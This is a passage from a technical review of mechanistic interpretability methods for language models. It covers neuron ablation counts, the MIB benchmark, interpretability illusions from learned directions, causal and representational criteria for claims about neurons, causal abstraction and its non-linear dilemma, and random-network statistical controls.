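| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
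| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The limit may be slightly stricter for large models, because their normal loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. Even so, the numbers correct the idea that a prediction depends on a handful of neurons. They don't contradict the 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve one margin, while these neurons have to preserve the predictions for all text. They also don't measure polysemanticity, since a large model could use 286,000 neurons at a token even if each had a single clear function.

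Each layer of Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. But when inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the limit.

The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, and these may already resemble one another. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

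### A benchmark for finding concepts

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares units by how well researchers can use them to change one step of a model's reasoning. In one task, the model adds 17 and 25, and the proposed algorithm carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The researchers replace the values of the units that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If these are the right units, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

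The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four rows come from multiple-choice science questions. "Position" is the place of the correct option in the list, and "letter" is the answer itself.

| Model and variable | Learned directions | Selected coordinates | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
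| Gemma 2 2B, position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Gemma 2 2B, letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Gemma 2 2B, carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that learned directions work best and that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. Averaged over layers, learned directions did better than the coordinates in five of the six rows, but in the best layer they did better in only three.

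The "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of hidden vectors such as the residual stream, and a trained mask selected sets of them. The results are therefore good evidence that learned directions are better units than residual-stream coordinates, but they do not show that learned directions are better than MLP neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantially better results on this part of the benchmark from newer methods that learn nonlinear functions of the hidden vector. These more flexible methods can find concepts that simpler ones miss, but they also have more freedom to find a way of controlling the output that the model does not normally use. This can happen even when the search is limited to a single direction.

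### How a learned direction can mislead

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. From an input x it computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, x. The first unit copies x but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. The third carries x to the output.

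Now suppose that a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, unaltered | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₁ patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, h₂ patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

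In the last row, the direction runs halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch divides the difference equally between the two units. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has in a normal run, and changes the output to 5. The patch appears to show that this direction carries the input, but it works by activating the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

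Real MLP blocks have many disconnected directions, along which the activations can change without changing the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each block maps 3,072 activations to an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of these directions are independent. A search can find the variation required in these directions.

The researchers trained a direction to represent the order of the names in sentences about Mary and John, using an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They compared it with a direction trained in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin of the correct name. A reduction of 100% brings the margin to zero, and a larger one reverses it. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no effect on the attention heads that copy the name.

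| What they patched | MLP block (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole vector | −8 | 123.6 |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks, since its effect hardly depends on the disconnected part and patching the whole vector has a similar effect. The MLP direction fails both. Patching the entire block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the block does not normally push the answer away from that name. The researchers even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem more broadly, listing sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods that can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

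### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next matrix ignores, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. In the toy network, the direction that runs through h₃ alone has one. When they remove that part, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The direction has lost 80% of its effect, so the test rejects the unit that carries the signal.

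The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on rescaling what remains of the direction to length one before patching along it, as Makelov and colleagues do. Both the h₃ direction and the misleading one then keep their full effect. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the h₃ direction only 20%. The toy network is too small for this test, because only one direction in it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues also call its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden units would make the two directions swap roles.

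The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. The MLP direction reduced the margin by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the answers, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with effects this large would together reverse the answer. Both groups agree that this block does not normally carry the order of the names and that the residual stream after it does. Wu and colleagues' own direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers.

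Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions to swap facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, using a single pair of facts for each direction. Such a direction may do no more than produce the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, which would detect this overfitting. These steps would not have detected the misleading direction for names, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested that one on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

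The MLP result could also mean that the block contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect similar directions in every MLP block that lies between two components exchanging a signal. The success with random weights is also evidence against it, since training could not have produced the cancellation.

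Patching one neuron carries less of this risk, because the activation that varies between inputs is the same one that affects the output. In the toy network, patching the units one at a time correctly picks out h₃. But two neurons with opposite write vectors and activations that are always equal cancel each other out, yet patching either one alone changes the output. Patching the whole block exposes this problem as well. The neuron for "an" in GPT-2 Large passes that check, since restoring its whole block had almost the same effect as restoring the neuron alone.

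## Theory of what an intervention can establish

Makelov's and Wu's teams agreed on much of what their patches did to GPT-2 but disagreed on what the results meant. Researchers use very similar experiments to argue that a neuron caused an answer, that it represents a concept, or that a model runs a particular algorithm. Philosophers and statisticians have tried to work out what each of these claims requires beyond a measured effect.

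### The claim that follows at once

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, applies this account to language models. The relation has a direction, because changing a neuron changes the logits but overwriting the logits doesn't change the neuron.

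Pearl's do-operator turns this idea into a calculation. On a single prompt x, a confounder can't produce the difference in the margin, M(x) − M(x | do(N = n)), because both runs use the same prompt and the same weights. The researcher can therefore conclude that changing this neuron from its normal value to n caused the difference on this prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the experiment uniquely determines this effect but does not determine whether a mechanism is located in the neuron.

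An ordinary ablation matches Woodward's definition except that the later layers recompute their values instead of staying fixed. If they stayed fixed, the ablation would measure only the neuron's direct contribution to the logits, and a neuron that works through later layers would count as an indirect cause.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. It requires only that some value of the neuron would change the output, and any value counts, even an activation of 1,000. An informative claim therefore includes the two values compared, the prompts, and the size of the effect.

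### "The neuron caused the answer"

A claim about what caused one particular answer is a claim about actual causation. The usual test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it. Researchers can apply this test to a neuron by ablating it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the test can mislead researchers about neural networks.

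One problem is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by Lewis's test neither rock broke it. Neurons A and B pose the same problem when the margin is 2 × max(A, B).

In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classifies the Hydra effect as preemption. Researchers can look for such a backup by ablating a known component and repeating the search. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there may be no known component to start from.

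Mueller recommends switching neurons on as well as off. With a singular subject, A and B are both 0, and setting either one to 1 raises the margin from 0 to 2, so each neuron can produce the effect. The researcher also needs a recording to confirm that both are active when the subject is plural.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He pointed out that effects in networks usually add up, so ablating one contributor has a measurable effect. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" are a possible case, since removing any one of them changed almost nothing, but later neurons may have compensated. Mueller argues that missing even a few redundant neurons matters because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

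The other problem is that dependence need not carry along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. Two neurons can have the same structure. Suppose that A lowers the margin by 2, and that a later neuron B copies A's activation and raises the margin by 2:

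B = A, M = 3 − 2A + 2B

| Run | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A set to 0, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The margin depends on B, and B depends on A, but ablating A leaves the margin at 3. This is the erasure pattern that McGrath and colleagues described. In the last row, B stays fixed, as Woodward's definition requires, and the result shows that A is a direct cause. Whether A "caused the answer" depends on whether the claim is about A's net effect or its effect along one route.

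This matters because Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, and evidence for each link does not by itself show that the start of the chain affects its end. It does if some value of A can produce each value of B and every path from A to the output runs through B, a condition that Mueller takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A single neuron will rarely meet this condition as B, since signals can travel around it. A whole residual vector is more likely to. However, a chain can still hold when the condition fails, and exact cancellation like that in the table is probably unusual. More often, A's effect on the output will be smaller than the separate links suggest.

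A search that keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can also miss what activates those components. Earlier researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia 70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show what activates it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome. This search found features for particular numbers, which feed features for sequences of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences.

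### "The neuron represents X"

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

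Harding takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks of a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions. They apply to parts of a model, and meeting them does not imply that the model as a whole understands anything.

The misrepresentation criterion is needed because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. For a neuron that seems to represent grammatical number, a suitable test is a case where the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the neuron has its plural value there, and setting it to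 its usual singular value makes the model write "is", the neuron misrepresented the subject as plural.

A good probe supports only the information criterion. Millière and Buckner prefer interventions partly for this reason, and partly because they doubt that evidence from probes is strong enough to refute a false hypothesis. They add that the change in behaviour after an intervention should fit the proposed representation and should not be explainable by an unusual internal state.

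Meeting the use criterion therefore takes more than showing that removing a neuron changes the output. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons lowered the margin, but those neurons carried almost no information about the question, so the model was not using such information from them. A better test changes only the value of the property. If a researcher replaces a neuron's activation on a plural sentence with its activation on a singular one, the model should switch from "are" to "is". If the claim is about number more broadly, the model should also switch from "their" to "its".

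Interventions are needed to establish use, but a strong effect alone, like that of the smallpox neuron in Qwen3-8B, leaves the information criterion untested.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties each representation to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also omits the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. For single neurons, Harding's narrower claims seem safer, because a neuron that affects the choice of verb may not affect the choice of pronoun.

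### "The model runs this algorithm"

A claim that a network implements an algorithm concerns several internal variables and how they combine. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test such claims. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, guesses which part of the network holds each of its variables, and makes the same change to a variable in the model and to the matching part of the network. If the outputs match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

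An interchange intervention is a patch whose result is predicted by a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), both should output 6. On (4, 5, 6), x + y is 9. If the researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but sets x + y to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) but gives the part that supposedly holds x + y the value it had on (4, 5, 6).

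This pair of inputs comes from an illustration by Geiger and colleagues. It would be a weak test by itself, because other algorithms also predict 12. With a different second input, the algorithms predict different outputs.

| What the patched part holds | Output with its value from (4, 5, 6) | Output with its value from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
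| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

The equality therefore has to hold across many pairs. Researchers test a sample of pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 theoretical treatment of the method, also defines interventions in which the patched value comes from a run that was itself patched.

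A variable in an algorithm can correspond to a single hidden unit in a network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a tiny network that outputs −1.2, which counts as "false", on a certain input. Changing one hidden unit from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". Setting the matching variable in a logical algorithm to "true" also changes the algorithm's output to "true".

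Geiger and colleagues tested whether two models had learned the logical procedure that generated the labels in a difficult inference task. A BERT-based model with 88% accuracy partly matched the procedure's causal structure, but an LSTM with 46% accuracy did not. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates abstractions that are only partially faithful, using GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. The paper compares the model's layers with five candidate states, in which the model has added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

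### When any algorithm fits

To test whether a model implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that converts a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The simplest map assigns certain neurons to each variable. Distributed alignment search assigns directions in activation space instead, which makes the map linear. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated nonlinear maps.

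Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some setting of each layer can produce every possible output;
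- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, from which a complicated enough map can recover the whole input. In the example of adding three numbers, the map could recover (1, 2, 3), compute 1 + 2, and give 3 as the value of x + y. When the researcher replaces this 3 with 9, the map could convert the result into any activations that make the network output 12. The addition would then take place in the map, even if the network never computes x + y.

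Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. For sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, their algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

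These results are less damaging than the theorem alone suggests, for reasons Sutter and colleagues themselves give. The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. In a simpler task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were not powerful enough.

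Researchers can therefore guard against this by testing on new inputs or by restricting the map. A linear map is a reasonable choice if the model encodes the variable linearly, but researchers need separate evidence for that. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that part of the solution came from the maps.

The objection is weakest when the variables are neurons, because the researcher patches activations without a trained map. The researcher still has some freedom in choosing among many sets of neurons. Neuron-based maps generally had the lowest accuracy in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, so a researcher using this stricter test may reject an algorithm whose variables are spread over directions in activation space.

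### Several explanations for one network

Identifiability is also a problem for explanations of whole networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting every neuron and connection outside it.

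Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. They had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or", or about 45,500 in total. A search that started from algorithms instead tried just two candidates and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

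The totals probably exaggerate the number of substantially different accounts, because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

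Choosing the smallest circuit does not always help, because A alone and B alone are equally small circuits when the margin is 2 × max(A, B). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves for an equivalent example that no preference for simplicity can decide between them, because the two neurons are interchangeable. More interventions can rule out both circuits. If the subject is singular and the researcher sets A to 1, the network's margin is 2, but the circuit without A predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit without B in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. Adding interventions never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large model it is hard to know which interventions to add.

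Some researchers accept several explanations of a model's behaviour, provided that they can use each one to predict and control that behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but someone who claims to have found the algorithm the model actually runs needs evidence against the alternatives.

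### Random networks and statistical tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the brain scans found areas that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

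Searching for neurons connected with a property can produce many false positives. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons. If a researcher tested each one at the 5% level and none had any systematic connection with the property, about 22,000 would still appear significant.

One straightforward check that the paper proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If K of B random copies score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

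p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048. The test also applies to interventions, because the score can be either a probe's accuracy or a measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. For a search over neurons, one could compare the largest effect in the trained model with the largest effect in each random copy, which would also correct for the number of neurons tested.

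Besides the sentiment probes, the paper tested probes for parts of speech in BERT, which did better than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers. It also tested whether probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from activations in Pythia 160M. The initial word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. In copies that kept these vectors but had random weights in every later block, the last layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, which is evidence that training added geographical structure.

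Beating a random network is an easy test, as the paper acknowledges. Yavuz's 12 neurons would probably pass it, because a random network has not learned to depend on a constant signal. The control that revealed this dependence used the neurons' values from another question. Researchers should therefore choose a control that tests the rival explanation. The paper also suggests shuffling the labels, randomising a single block, and using partly trained versions of the model.

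Statistical tests cannot solve the problem of identifiability, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. The paper mainly proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical inference from limited data. They should report its uncertainty, the inputs and interventions it covers, the kinds of explanation they considered, and the alternatives that remain. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. The paper applies these rules to hypothesis testing and exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses worth testing.
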